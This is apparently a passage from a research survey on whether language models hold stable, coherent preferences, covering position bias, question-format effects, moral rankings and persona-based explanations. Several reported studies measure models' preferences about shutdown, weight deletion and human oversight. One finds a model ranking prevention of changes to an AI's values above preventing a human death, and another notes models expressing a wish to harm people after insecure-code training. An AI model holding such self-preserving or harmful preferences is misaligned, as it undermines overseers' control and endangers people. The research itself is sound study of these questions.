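- The model chose between two versions of one task, with the longer version containing twice as many items. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors.
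- The model chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the 200 questions came from the website Quora.
- The model chose between two work assignments from GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks in 44 occupations.

Among tasks with the same length of output, models usually picked the shorter version more often when the task was tedious. They also had strong preferences among types of question, favouring explanations of concepts over ethical judgments and product recommendations. The gap between a model's most and least preferred types was typically large enough for the favourite to win 97% of direct comparisons.

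On the Quora-style questions, more capable models had fewer preference cycles (a correlation of −0.67 between capability and cycle rate) and stronger preferences (a correlation of 0.51). These findings extend the earlier result to newer models and to choices that lead to actual work.

Some of the trend comes from position bias, the tendency to pick an option because of where it appears. On the work assignments, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by odds of 257 to 1. Wang and colleagues removed position bias when they estimated how strong the preferences were, but they counted cycles from the raw choices. When they excluded the models with strong position bias, the correlation with cycles weakened to −0.60 on the questions and to −0.25 on the work assignments. Only 13 models were left in the work-assignment comparison, so that correlation could easily be chance.

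Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all twenty models, because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. This is reasonable if the aim is to describe behaviour, but less helpful to someone who argues that preferences are stable beneath the noise. If position bias is noise that hides a preference, the answers of a model with less bias reflect its preferences more accurately, but those preferences aren't necessarily more coherent.

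### The earlier comparison with people

Moore and colleagues argued in 2024 that large models are fairly consistent on questions about values. Their dataset contains about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, including translations between English and Chinese, German or Japanese. They also asked 165 people about controversial American topics, giving 84 of them several related questions on one topic and the other 81 paraphrases of the same question. Models with at least 34 billion parameters were at least as consistent as the people. On related questions, the average inconsistency was 0.29 for people and 0.19 for the larger post-trained Llama 3, on a scale where a complete reversal scores about 0.46.

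The comparison is somewhat unfair to the people, though. Moore and colleagues had probabilities for the models' multiple-choice answers but only a single choice from each person. A nearly undecided person who switches from "yes" to "no" therefore counts as having completely reversed, while a model whose probability of "yes" falls from 55% to 45% counts as having hardly moved, even though its most likely answer has changed too.

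The models were less consistent on controversial topics, and the gap was larger for some models than for others. Across related questions, Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent on uncontroversial topics as on controversial ones, while GPT-4o was only about 17% more consistent. Llama 3's inconsistency score was about 0.4 on euthanasia, which is close to a complete reversal, and 0 on women's rights. On the stable-preference view, Llama 3 has a firm preference on women's rights but is nearly tied on euthanasia.

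The study also found that base models were generally more consistent than their post-trained versions, and about equally consistent on every topic. The base version of Llama 3 scored between 0.07 and 0.20 on all of them. This is harder to square with stable preferences, because if consistency came from firm preferences, the post-trained models should have been more consistent. The measure may partly explain the result because, like the one Scherrer and colleagues used, it counts a steady 50-50 split as consistent.

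### Can one set of utilities explain stated prices?

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), Ford, Bahk and colleagues tested whether how much a model prefers one option to another is stable when it has to answer in dollars. They described a person's tastes in each prompt. In some prompts, they asked for the highest price that person would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. In others, they showed two priced offers and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

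The two kinds of question should give matching answers. Suppose a model estimates that the person would pay up to $400 for flight X and $350 for flight Y, and the tickets cost $300 and $280. Buying X would leave the person $100 better off, and buying Y $70. When the model compares the two offers directly, its answer should be that Y must become $30 cheaper to be as good a deal as X.

Ford and colleagues put 300 questions to six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and averaged 15 answers to each. They divided the questions into nine groups and, for each group, looked for one set of dollar values that could reproduce the averages. A statistical test rejected this possibility in all nine groups for five models, and in four groups for Qwen 3.6 27B. Qwen wasn't necessarily more consistent. It had the largest average error on hotels, and noisier answers would make a mismatch harder to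 detect.

The best-fitting values missed by an average of 1.6% to 6.1% of the typical listed price for flights and apartments, and by 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. Averaging reduces sampling noise, so these mismatches are systematic differences between answers to different questions, not the random variation that the Thurstonian model describes.

A defender can reply that the order of preference mostly stayed the same. The two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers in only 2.1% to 12.5% of comparisons, depending on the model. The models were also estimating someone else's willingness to pay, so a mismatch may reflect a mistake about that person rather than instability in the model's own preferences. People's stated prices also depend on how the question is worded, and Ford and colleagues did not run the test on people. These points limit what can be concluded from the result, but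 a user who needs dollar values from a model still can't assume they will be consistent.

### Do moral choices fit a ranking?

Sampling noise is an even weaker explanation for the results of *Do large language models rank moral values?*, which used the models' probabilities instead of sampled answers. In a Thurstonian model, the option with the higher mean has a probability above 50%, however large the standard deviations are. The exact probabilities therefore can't form a cycle, even though individual answers can. Yet in 24 of the 60 sets of choices, no ranking of the seven moral principles agreed with the model's majority choice in every pair.

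The study found far more sets that fit a ranking than chance would produce. Seven principles form 21 pairs, and if each pair went either way at random, fewer than one set in 400 would fit. But position bias could account for some of the fits. If the prompts present the principles in a fixed order, a model that always picks the first situation will produce a perfect ranking, which will reverse when the situations are swapped. Something close to this happened with one of Grok's sets, where physical harm went from the worst violation to the second least bad.

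When the researchers required a probability of at least 90% in every pair, the answers fit a ranking in only eight of the 60 sets, six of them from GPT-5.2. DeepSeek's answers fit a ranking in nine of its twelve sets under the looser rule but in none under the stricter one.

A defender of this view might average the probabilities to remove the remaining noise. When the researchers did this across each model's twelve sets, four of the five models had a clear ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. But these rankings did not match the ones in the individual sets, and the researchers concluded that averaging had created the clear rankings. In this invented example of how that can happen, the numbers are the probabilities of choosing the first option over the second.

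| Pair | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* over *y* | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.525 |
| *y* over *z* | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.525 |
| *x* over *z* | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |

Both sets contain a cycle, but their average ranks *x* first, *y* second and *z* third. The twelve sets in the study described different situations at different levels of severity, so averaging them combined answers to different questions. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over the two orders in which the same pair of options can be presented, which is easier to justify because the order should not matter.

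The moral study switched reasoning off because its method required the probabilities of the first token, and models that reason before answering may answer more consistently. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, models that reasoned had about a quarter as much position bias on the work assignments as models that didn't. The moral study also took its labels and severity ratings from people, without checking whether the models agreed. Differences between the particular situations may partly explain a failure to rank the principles, but they can't explain a cycle within a single set, where each principle appears as one fixed situation.

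### Do preferred outcomes act as incentives?

A model's preferences can fit a utility function very well and still have no effect on how hard it works. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models in four areas, such as saving different numbers of people from different countries. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and 88.9% in the worst of the 28 fits. This confirms that such choices can be highly orderly in more recent models.

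The researchers then used the outcomes as prizes. For a competition, a model wrote an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical incident or a translation. They told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in another. A panel of three language models compared the two entries without seeing the prizes.

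Across 8,400 comparisons, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, excluding ties, which is indistinguishable from chance. Neither larger differences in utility nor letting the models reason before writing an essay helped. The models could have done better, since telling them directly how important it was to perform well produced the better entry 76.8% of the time.

One defence is that the models had no reason to believe in the sponsor, or treated the prize as irrelevant to the task. However, when the prize was funding for a harmful cause, their entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries written for no stated cause, which suggests that some outcomes can affect a model's work. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the effect may come from that training rather than from the fitted utilities.

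Defenders can also reply that a preference need not be an incentive. Wang and colleagues define preferences as dispositions to choose one thing over another, and the models they tested showed them when choosing what to work on. Fitted utilities can also predict choices outside the A-or-B format. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The evidence for stable preferences is mostly about choosing, though, and choosing a painting is different from writing a better essay to save one.

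A capable model's preferences can therefore be called stable in a limited sense. In its default character and within one question format, the model consistently tends to choose some outcomes over others, most reliably when they are far apart in its ranking. When they are close, position and wording can decide the answer, and averaging the answers may produce a ranking that the model doesn't follow in any particular case. The fitted utilities help predict further choices of the same kind, but they don't reliably measure how much more the model values one outcome than another, or show that it will work towards the outcomes it chooses.

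## The view that the answer is made by the way the question is put

Most of the evidence for stable preferences comes from a single question format, the forced choice. On a rival view, the format largely produces the preferences it measures, because the model has no settled ranking to uncover. It has many partial tendencies, such as agreeing with statements, declining to take sides and following instructions, and the form of the question determines which of them shapes the answer. People who hold this view can accept that fitted utilities predict a model's next forced choice, but they expect the same utilities to predict poorly when the model has to name a price, give something up or write an essay.

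### From multiple choice to free text

The Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire, asks whether the respondent agrees with 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned", and has no neutral option. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave it to ten models and found that all of them often failed to pick an option unless they were told they had to. Without that requirement, the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, chose an option for 75.8% of the propositions, and three of the four GPT models never chose one. Adding pressure helped with some models, but the two GPT-4 versions gave hardly any usable answers even when told that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die.

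Röttger and colleagues then took two models that did comply, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, and varied the question. Small changes to the opening words, such as "view" instead of "opinion", produced contradictory answers on 14 propositions for Mistral and 23 for GPT-3.5. They also replaced the multiple-choice options with writing tasks, such as a blog post that had to take a clear stance. On about a third of the propositions, a model that had mostly agreed in multiple choice mostly disagreed in writing.

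No proposition moved from disagreement to agreement. Random noise would have produced changes in both directions, so the format must have had a systematic effect, perhaps because a list of options makes a model more likely to agree. Both models also stayed in the test's left-libertarian quarter throughout, so their broad political leaning persisted despite the rewording. The researchers recommend "local" claims about a model's opinions, limited to the setting tested.

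Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, made smaller changes and used larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They listed the options of 180 opinion-survey questions in ascending or descending order, and asked for either the option's number or its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation of people's answers between countries.

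The same researchers had models judge 600 pairs of cover letters, rewritten to express opposite cultural values such as individualism and collectivism. Rating each letter separately, instead of comparing the two, significantly changed the results on three of the six cultural dimensions. Switching between four-, five- and six-point scales significantly changed them on five, and asking for reasons first did so on three. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) also found that asking for reasoning first affected how closely a model's values appeared to match people's.

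Khan and colleagues also tested a well-known result from Mazeika and colleagues, that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. GPT-4o again ranked the countries when it answered on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but it chose "No preference" for every pair when a five-point scale included that answer.

The original ranking could still reflect a real preference. A model with a slight lean would show it on the four-point scale but could choose the midpoint on the five-point one, especially if it had been trained to treat lives as equal. But the ranking alone can't show how slight a lean is.

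Some format effects can't be defended this way. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated an experiment in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. Changing the options' labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" often reversed a model's preference. The original scenarios had also paired some labels with some kinds of victim more often than others, and balancing the pairings showed that some models were choosing more or less at random. A label has no bearing on which group should be spared, so the reversals can't reflect a considered view, though the models tested were older ones, such as Llama 2 7B.

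### Trade-offs and the dispute over coherence

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) replaced the choice between outcomes with a game. The model picks 1, 2 or 3, receives that many points, and is instructed to maximise its points. In five versions, picking 3 also brings a penalty for the model, such as shutdown, deletion or less computing power, at a level from 0 to 10. In a sixth, picking 2 earns the model free time. A model averse to the penalty should pick 3 when the level is low and a lower number when it is high.

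The researchers put each version to eight models 50 times per level and fitted a curve for the probability of picking 3 at level $r$:

$$P(3) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1 r)}}$$

The switch point, where this probability is one half, is $-\beta_0/\beta_1$. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a switch point of 4.50 for deletion, and took the points until the risk reached about 50%. Claude Opus 4.1 had a switch point of 0.50, so it gave up the points at any risk above zero.

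Only five of the 48 combinations of model and outcome (10.4%) showed what the researchers count as a coherent preference, a large change in choices that was either gradual or a clean switch. Another 26 (54.2%) showed no trade-off. The classification is strict, requiring choices to move in one direction across all eleven levels, so this result conflicts less than it seems to with the orderly utilities of the previous section. If a model's true chance of taking the points is 90% at two neighbouring levels, the counts out of 50 will move the wrong way more than 40% of the time, so sampling noise alone can disqualify an orderly preference. GPT-4o went from always taking the points to never taking them as the risk of deletion rose, but the researchers still classed its trade-off as weak.

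The "no trade-off" group is also hard to interpret. Some models in it gave the same answer at every level, which is consistent. But a model that kept taking the points may have been indifferent to shutdown or may have been following the instruction to maximise its points.

The utility and trade-off studies used different outcomes and models as well as different formats, so comparing them can't reveal which difference matters.

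### The same outcomes in five formats

Hung's experiment removes that ambiguity, because only the format changed. Besides shutdown, his 15 outcomes included deletion of the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), repetitive work, criticism and human oversight. The eight models, among them GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, answered five times in each of these formats:

- a forced choice between two outcomes, in the wording of Mazeika and colleagues;
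- the points game with numbered levels of cost, in the wording of Mikaelson and colleagues;
- a similar game with the levels described in words;
- a direct question about the rate at which one outcome trades against another;
- a prediction of which outcome the model was about to choose.

Each format gives every outcome a score, with higher scores meaning that the model is more willing to accept the outcome. Utilities, thresholds and exchange rates have different units, so Hung rescaled each model's scores within each format to make them comparable. He then divided the variance of the scores (a measure of their spread) among the factors associated with it.

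Suppose one model accepts shutdown more readily than the others. If it does so in all five formats, the difference counts toward the part of its profile that the formats share. If it does so in the forced choice but not in the points games, the difference counts toward the part that changes with format. Differences between repeats of the same question count as residual.

| Source of variation | Variance |
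|---|---|
| Outcomes that all models accept more readily, whatever the format | 0.1883 |
| Outcomes that all models accept more readily in some formats than in others | 0.3124 |
| A model's own profile, shared by all formats | 0.0279 |
| A model's own profile, changing with the format | 0.1963 |
| Residual | 0.3279 |

Format dependence is the changing part of a model's own profile divided by the whole of it:

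$$\frac{0.1963}{0.0279+0.1963} = 0.876$$

87.6% of what distinguishes one model's preferences from another's depends on the question format. Noisy data would produce some format dependence even if the format had no effect. To see how much, Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which each model answered from a single profile in every format. The share averaged 27.8% in these simulations and never exceeded 44.2%.

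The same variances show how well the experiment would reproduce a model's profile with new formats and new repeats. Averaging over more formats shrinks the part that changes with format, and averaging over more answers shrinks the residual. With $F$ formats and $n$ repeats in each, reliability is

$$R = \frac{0.0279}{0.0279+\dfrac{0.1963}{F}+\dfrac{0.3279}{Fn}}$$

With five formats and five repeats, the score is 0.348 on a scale where 1 is perfect (0.0279/(0.0279 + 0.0393 + 0.0131)). With one format and one repeat, it is 0.051.

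| Formats | Repeats in each | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.051 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.096 |
| 1 | unlimited | 0.124 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.348 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.516 |
| 40 | 5 | 0.810 |

Repeating one question indefinitely averages out the residual but not the effect of the format, so reliability can't rise above 0.124. A tester who sees the same answer a thousand times may therefore have learned much more about that question than about the model. Hung calculates that it would take about 38 formats to reach 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases.

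These figures reflect only the differences between models, not the preferences they share. A preference that every model has, such as preferring engaging work to being deleted, is still a preference of each model. Including the shared preferences, along with the format effects that all models share, raises reliability from 0.348 to 0.65 with five formats and five repeats, and from 0.051 to 0.21 with one format and one repeat. A single format is still a poor guide to a model's ranking of these outcomes, but a better one than Hung's headline figure suggests.

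#### Where the formats agree

Scores from different formats agree when the questions are nearly the same. Averaged over the eight models, scores from the forced choice and from the prediction of that choice correlated at 0.99, and scores from the two points games at 0.86. But scores from the forced choice and from the points game with numbered levels correlated at 0.01. This estimate is rough because there were only 15 outcomes, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. Two measures of the same ranking should correlate far more strongly than even 0.5.

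Preferences about human oversight were much more reliable. When Hung repeated the analysis for each outcome separately, oversight had a reliability of 0.894, followed by criticism at 0.769 and the properties of a successor model at 0.746. Reliability was zero for four outcomes, including weight deletion and the loss of memory between conversations.

An outcome's reliability in this analysis depends on whether the models that accept it more readily in one format also do so in the others. A reliability of zero can therefore mean that the models have no stable view of the outcome, or that they share one. The figure for oversight also needs some caution, because it is the highest of 15 estimates, each based on differences between just five models.

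#### What limits the result

The variance analysis needs a score in every cell, so Hung had to drop Claude, Llama and Hermes (a model built on Llama's weights), leaving five models. Claude refused 18.4% of the questions and answered exactly zero to every scored question about exchange rates. Hermes often reached its answer length limit. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) warns that refusals in surveys of values don't remove answers at random. The same is true of refusals like Claude's, so the five remaining models may not represent all eight.

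Hung kept Gemini in the analysis, although 96% of its exchange-rate answers were also zero. Rescaling answers that are nearly all the same gives great weight to the few that differ. But the result doesn't depend on Gemini or on exchange rates, since format dependence stayed between 0.784 and 0.934 when Hung removed any single model or format.

Two of the correlations between formats were negative, including one of −0.29 between the forced choice and the points game with levels in words. Hung had to write the favourable end of that game's scale himself, because the original study had only an unfavourable version. If he accidentally reversed the direction, the negative correlations would be a scoring error. A reversal wouldn't explain the correlation of 0.01, which involves the other game.

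### Principles, concrete cases and longer answers

Other researchers have compared what a model endorses in general with what it chooses in a particular case. In *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025), GPT-4.1 answered yes when asked whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It also chose to steer a car into one person to save five pedestrians, but when swerving would kill two people, it chose to let the five die.

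Gu and colleagues wrote 23 such general questions, each with several concrete cases, and compared how often a model favoured a principle in the general questions with how often it did in the cases. The average difference was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, on a scale from 0 to 1. They left Claude out because it gave neutral answers to about 84% of the general questions.

These averages overstate the inconsistency. The researchers counted every difference as positive, so sampling noise adds to the total instead of cancelling out. The questions in some pairs are also about different things. One general question is whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner. In the matching cases, GPT-4.1 chose the better-looking partner when the prompt named it Peter and the richer one when the prompt named it Kate. This suggests a gender stereotype, but it doesn't contradict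 a claim about people in general.

How closely a model's abstract preferences match its choices in specific cases also depends on which answers the prompt permits. Mahajan and colleagues ranked models' preferences among 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, first from abstract comparisons and then from choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side in both, its two rankings correlated at about 0.2. When it could give a neutral answer to the abstract questions, and the researchers ignored those answers, the correlation rose to about 0.7. Part of the apparent inconsistency therefore came from forcing the model to answer where it had no firm view. When neutral answers were available in the dilemmas too, many models chose them so often that the correlations fell to around zero or below.

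The length of an answer also matters. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, small models from five families chose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas, and the researchers inferred from these short answers which values each model prioritized. The models also wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about each dilemma, most important first. The values inferred from the short answers correlated only weakly with those that came first in the long ones, and post-training improved the match only modestly.

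That comparison changes both the length of the answers and the method of inferring values. Comparing long answers with each other is fairer because only the number of arguments differs. Rankings from 10 and 20 arguments were fairly similar, but rankings from 5 arguments were less similar to either. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

Even in a forced choice, a model's answer can depend on what task it is doing at the time. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. In one experiment the models compared countries on questions such as which has "better vibes". For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task significantly altered the choices in 37% of comparisons, against 10% for paraphrasing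 and 5% for changing the temperature. The test has a 5% false-positive rate, so temperature had no detectable effect.

Trhlik and colleagues also fitted utilities to 50 outcomes. The overall rankings barely changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96, but how much one outcome was worth relative to another changed more. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest of the five exchange rates was 2.47 times the smallest. Noise accounts for some of that gap, because five noisy estimates would differ even if the true rate stayed the same. Some outcomes also switched order. When the task was a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing a death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur, but it did so for none of them when it had no task.

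### Could the formats be measuring different things?

A defender of stable preferences can reply that a price, a choice and a threshold are different quantities, and that people's answers also vary among them. Someone may choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, yet name a higher price for the unlikely one. Economists call this a preference reversal. According to *Preference reversal in quantum decision theory* (2015), people reverse because they give the size of the payoff more weight when they set a price than when they choose. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) found the same pattern with delayed payments, where people tended to choose the earlier payment but put a higher value on the later one.

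These reversals follow a rule, so a researcher can predict which option will gain when people price the options instead of choosing between them. Because the reversals are predictable, researchers don't conclude that people have no preferences about money. The same reasoning should apply to format effects in language models if they are equally predictable.

In Hung's data, shifts shared by all the models account for about 61% of the variance due to format (0.3124 out of 0.5087). Unlike the other formats, the points games plausibly also measure how bad an outcome must be before a model disobeys an instruction to collect points. Trhlik and colleagues also found shared shifts. All five models favoured countries of the Global South more than usual when writing a video script, and those of the Global North more than usual when they had no task.

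A shared shift could also come from a shared bias. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) asked models to vote on a tax and, separately, to name the highest tax they would accept. Claude Haiku's typical maximum ranged from $575 to $1,650 a year, depending on the scenario, but it voted yes to $3,000 every time, even with a lower income. This is hard to describe as a second kind of preference, because a model that votes yes whatever the price is probably just agreeing with the question.

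Several checks would help to separate a real difference from noise or bias. The familiar checks, which are repeating a question, rewording it and changing its content, apply to each format separately. In an encouraging result, *PriceBench* (2026) had six models choose hotels or similar offers as booking agents, and changing the layout or asking for reasoning never reversed how a model weighed price against quality wherever the test could estimate both. Noise should show up mainly in near-ties. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), an option's position decided none of the choices where one option was plainly better and 42% of those between equally good ones.

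The most demanding check is whether a model's answers in one format predict what it does in other tasks. If thresholds measure a willingness to give something up, they should predict what a model sacrifices in a new task better than forced choices do. *STONIC* (2026) is suited to part of this check because it presents 5,144 situations to 35 model configurations as ratings, choices and free text, and tests whether the ratings predict the choices. If a format passed such a test, that would be some evidence that it measures a distinct kind of preference, even if its results disagreed with those of every other format. If its answers predicted only repeat answers in the same format, the simpler explanation would be that the way the question was put had produced them.

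## The view that the answer belongs to the character being played

When a user asks an assistant whether it would rather solve an equation or write a poem, the reply comes from a character, and a different prompt can produce a character with the opposite taste. On this view, preferences belong to the characters, and the model that produces them has none of its own. Answers vary when the prompt leaves open who is answering, or when the character has no settled opinion on the matter. The argument has four steps:

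1. By learning to predict text, a model learns to continue the words of many characters.
2. Post-training selects one of them, the assistant, and refines it.
3. The assistant remains unspecified on many matters of taste and value, so its answers to questions about them vary.
4. A role prompt supplies some of what is missing, so it should make the answers steadier.

Published accounts of language models support the first two claims. The claims about gaps in the character and about role prompts, which are the ones relevant to how consistently models answer, are mostly inference.

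### How post-training turns many characters into one

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that a base model learns to play characters because its training text includes novels, screenplays, biographies and interviews. To continue such text well, it has to produce what a particular speaker would plausibly say next. If the prompt introduces a helpful assistant, the most plausible continuation is a helpful reply. Many characters fit the conversation so far, and each new reply rules some of them out, so the character is not fixed in advance.

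They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. A person would choose the object at the start, but the chatbot only gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user gives up, asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits its earlier answers.

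A preference could arise in the same way. If nothing in a conversation bears on cats or dogs, the model's preference may be set only when it produces the word "dogs", and it may produce "cats" in the next conversation. Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot could avoid the problem in the game by writing the object down in a hidden monologue. Models that reason before answering can do this, but the note doesn't carry over to a new conversation.

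Their account is about base models, and they say it is unclear how well it holds after further training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend it to post-trained assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. They treat each training example as evidence about who the assistant is, and say that rewarding a reply makes the model more like the sort of character who would give it.

This view explains some odd results. Models trained to write insecure code later expressed a wish to harm people. This doesn't happen when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, because writing it is then no sign of malice. Similarly, a model trained to use archaic bird names gave 38 as the number of US states. Someone who uses those names probably lives in the nineteenth century, when the country had 38.

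Studies of models' internal activity also support this view. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that simple classifiers detected emotional content as accurately from the internal activity of base models as from that of post-trained models, so post-training seems to reuse what the base model had learned about emotion. Marks and colleagues also cite research that found some features only in post-trained models, although in one study these were under 1% of the total. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its character explains.

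### Gaps in the character, and how a role might fill them

The idea that the assistant is unspecified comes from nostalgebraist's essay *the void* (2025). According to Jan's summary in *jan s shortform*, the essay points out that the first helpful AI assistants had no precedent in the training text. The system message and further training constrained the new character only lightly. Text about AI assistants later entered the training data and gave the next generation of models more information about the character. If this is right, the character should have fewer gaps in newer models. This is consistent with Madur's finding that recent models' moral verdicts changed little when the questions were repeated.

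A model may answer a preference question the same way every time even if its developers never specified an answer, because it may borrow one from characters in its training text. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies", presumably because most of the speakers in that text are human. A preference borrowed this way could be as steady as one that developers chose.

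The final step is that a role prompt makes up for what is missing. *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024) describes role prompts as making a model favour characters that suit the task. To see whether that should steady the answers, it helps to separate the choice of character from the way the character answers, as *R²A* (2026) does. For a list of possible characters $z$, the probability of answer $a$ to question $x$ under role prompt $r$ is

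$$P(a \mid x,r)=\sum_z q(z \mid x,r)\,P(a \mid x,z)$$

where $q$ is the probability that the model plays character $z$. This describes behaviour, and the model need not have separate parts for the two stages. If the answers are scores $s$, their variance (the square of the spread) also divides in two:

$$\operatorname{Var}(s)=E_z[\operatorname{Var}(s \mid z)]+\operatorname{Var}_z(E[s \mid z])$$

The first term is the average variance within each character's answers, and the second is the variance between the characters' average answers. Suppose that, without a role prompt, a model answers an item half the time as a character who averages 2 and half the time as one who averages 4, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 over repeated runs. The total variance is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, so the standard deviation is about 1.12. A role prompt that always selects the second character reduces it to 0.5.

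If the default character already averaged 2 with a spread of 0.5, the same prompt would move the average to 4 but leave the spread unchanged. A vague role could even make consistent answers vary more, because "You are extraverted" fits many people who disagree about most other things. The character view therefore predicts a narrower spread only where the role specifies an answer that the default character leaves open.

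### A probe for the preferences of different characters

If preferences belong to characters, the preferences represented in a model's internal activity should change with its role. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had each model choose which of two tasks to complete, and fitted a utility to every task using Mazeika and colleagues' method. The 6,000 tasks included mathematics problems, stories and harmful requests.

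As a model reads a task, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Gilg and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts the task's utility from them:

$$\hat{\mu}=w^{\top}x+b$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations at the end of the task prompt, $w$ holds one weight for each activation, and $b$ is a constant. The researchers fitted the weights on 4,000 tasks, using only the default character's choices. They used another 1,000 tasks to tune the fit and the last 1,000 to test it.

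On the test tasks, the predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen. When the researchers left a whole topic out of training, the correlations were still 0.834 and 0.872. A probe that used a separate model's representation of the task text did worse, so task content probably doesn't account for all of this accuracy.

The researchers then applied Gemma's probe to other roles. They compared seven characters, the default and six created with prompts: a mathematician, a power-seeking strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI called Aura that believes it has experiences, and an "evil" character who enjoys cruelty. They chose these six because their preferences differed from one another. By contrast, the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." hardly changed Gemma's preferences, and the utilities with and without it correlated at 0.975 on 200 tasks.

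#### What the evil character's result shows

The evil character's utilities had a slight negative correlation with the default's (−0.146). If the probe had tracked only the default's preferences, its predictions for the evil character should also have correlated slightly negatively with that character's utilities. Instead, the correlation was 0.243. Since the weights were unchanged, the activations must have differed. Some of the same internal machinery seems to represent the preferences of whichever character the model is playing.

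Alternatively, the role may have changed nothing relevant inside the model, and the probe's errors happened to match the evil character's preferences. This would produce 0.243 only if the probe's predictions and the evil character's utilities correlated at about 0.75 after accounting for the default's utilities, which is implausibly high for a coincidence.

The correlation of 0.243 is still weak. The probe accounts for about 6% of the variation in the evil character's utilities (the square of the correlation), compared with 75% for the default's. With 1,000 test tasks, the correlation is clearly above zero, but the probe would be of little use for predicting which task the evil character will choose.

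A second test shows the change of content more directly. Gilg and colleagues took 500 harmful tasks, paired each with a harmless one on the same topic, and read the probe after a reply that carried out the task. On average, harmful tasks scored 4.52 points lower than harmless ones in the default role but 1.15 points higher in the evil role. The probe based on the separate text model still scored harmful tasks lower in both roles. The reversal appeared only in Gemma, while in Qwen the gap shrank without changing sign.

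#### How much the characters share

The sharing extends beyond the default character. The researchers trained a probe on each of the seven characters and tested it on the other six. In all 42 combinations, the probe predicted the tested character's utilities better than the training character's utilities did. But among the six prompted characters, the probe's predictions correlated more strongly on average with the utilities of the training character (0.67) than with those of the tested character (0.43).

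The researchers also changed Gemma's choices by adding a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations for one task and subtracting it from those for the other. Across the six prompted roles, this moved the chance of choosing the first task from about 5% to about 95%. It could make even the evil character pick a harmless task, so the probe measures more than obedience to the role prompt. The method had no comparable effect on Qwen, so the causal evidence comes from one model.

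Results are mixed for characters trained into a model rather than prompted. For eleven such versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the original model's probe again predicted the characters' preferences better than its utilities did. But when Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen to be a sadist, the default model's probe was nearly useless for predicting the sadist's preferences (a correlation of −0.10), as was the sadist's probe for predicting the default's (0.05). They suggest that smaller models may use one shared representation for several characters' preferences, while larger models keep them separate.

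Role prompts can give a model very specific tastes, at least as the probe measures them. When the researchers changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography to add an interest, the probe singled out the matching task from 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma. But the experiments don't show whether a role makes answers steadier, because the researchers measured each character's preferences without comparing how much its answers vary between runs.

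### What post-training does to steadiness

If post-training selects one character from many, a model should give steadier answers afterwards. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared six base models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. Each model answered questionnaires on the Big Five and self-regulation three times for each combination of three ordinary system prompts and three temperatures, giving 27 answers per item.

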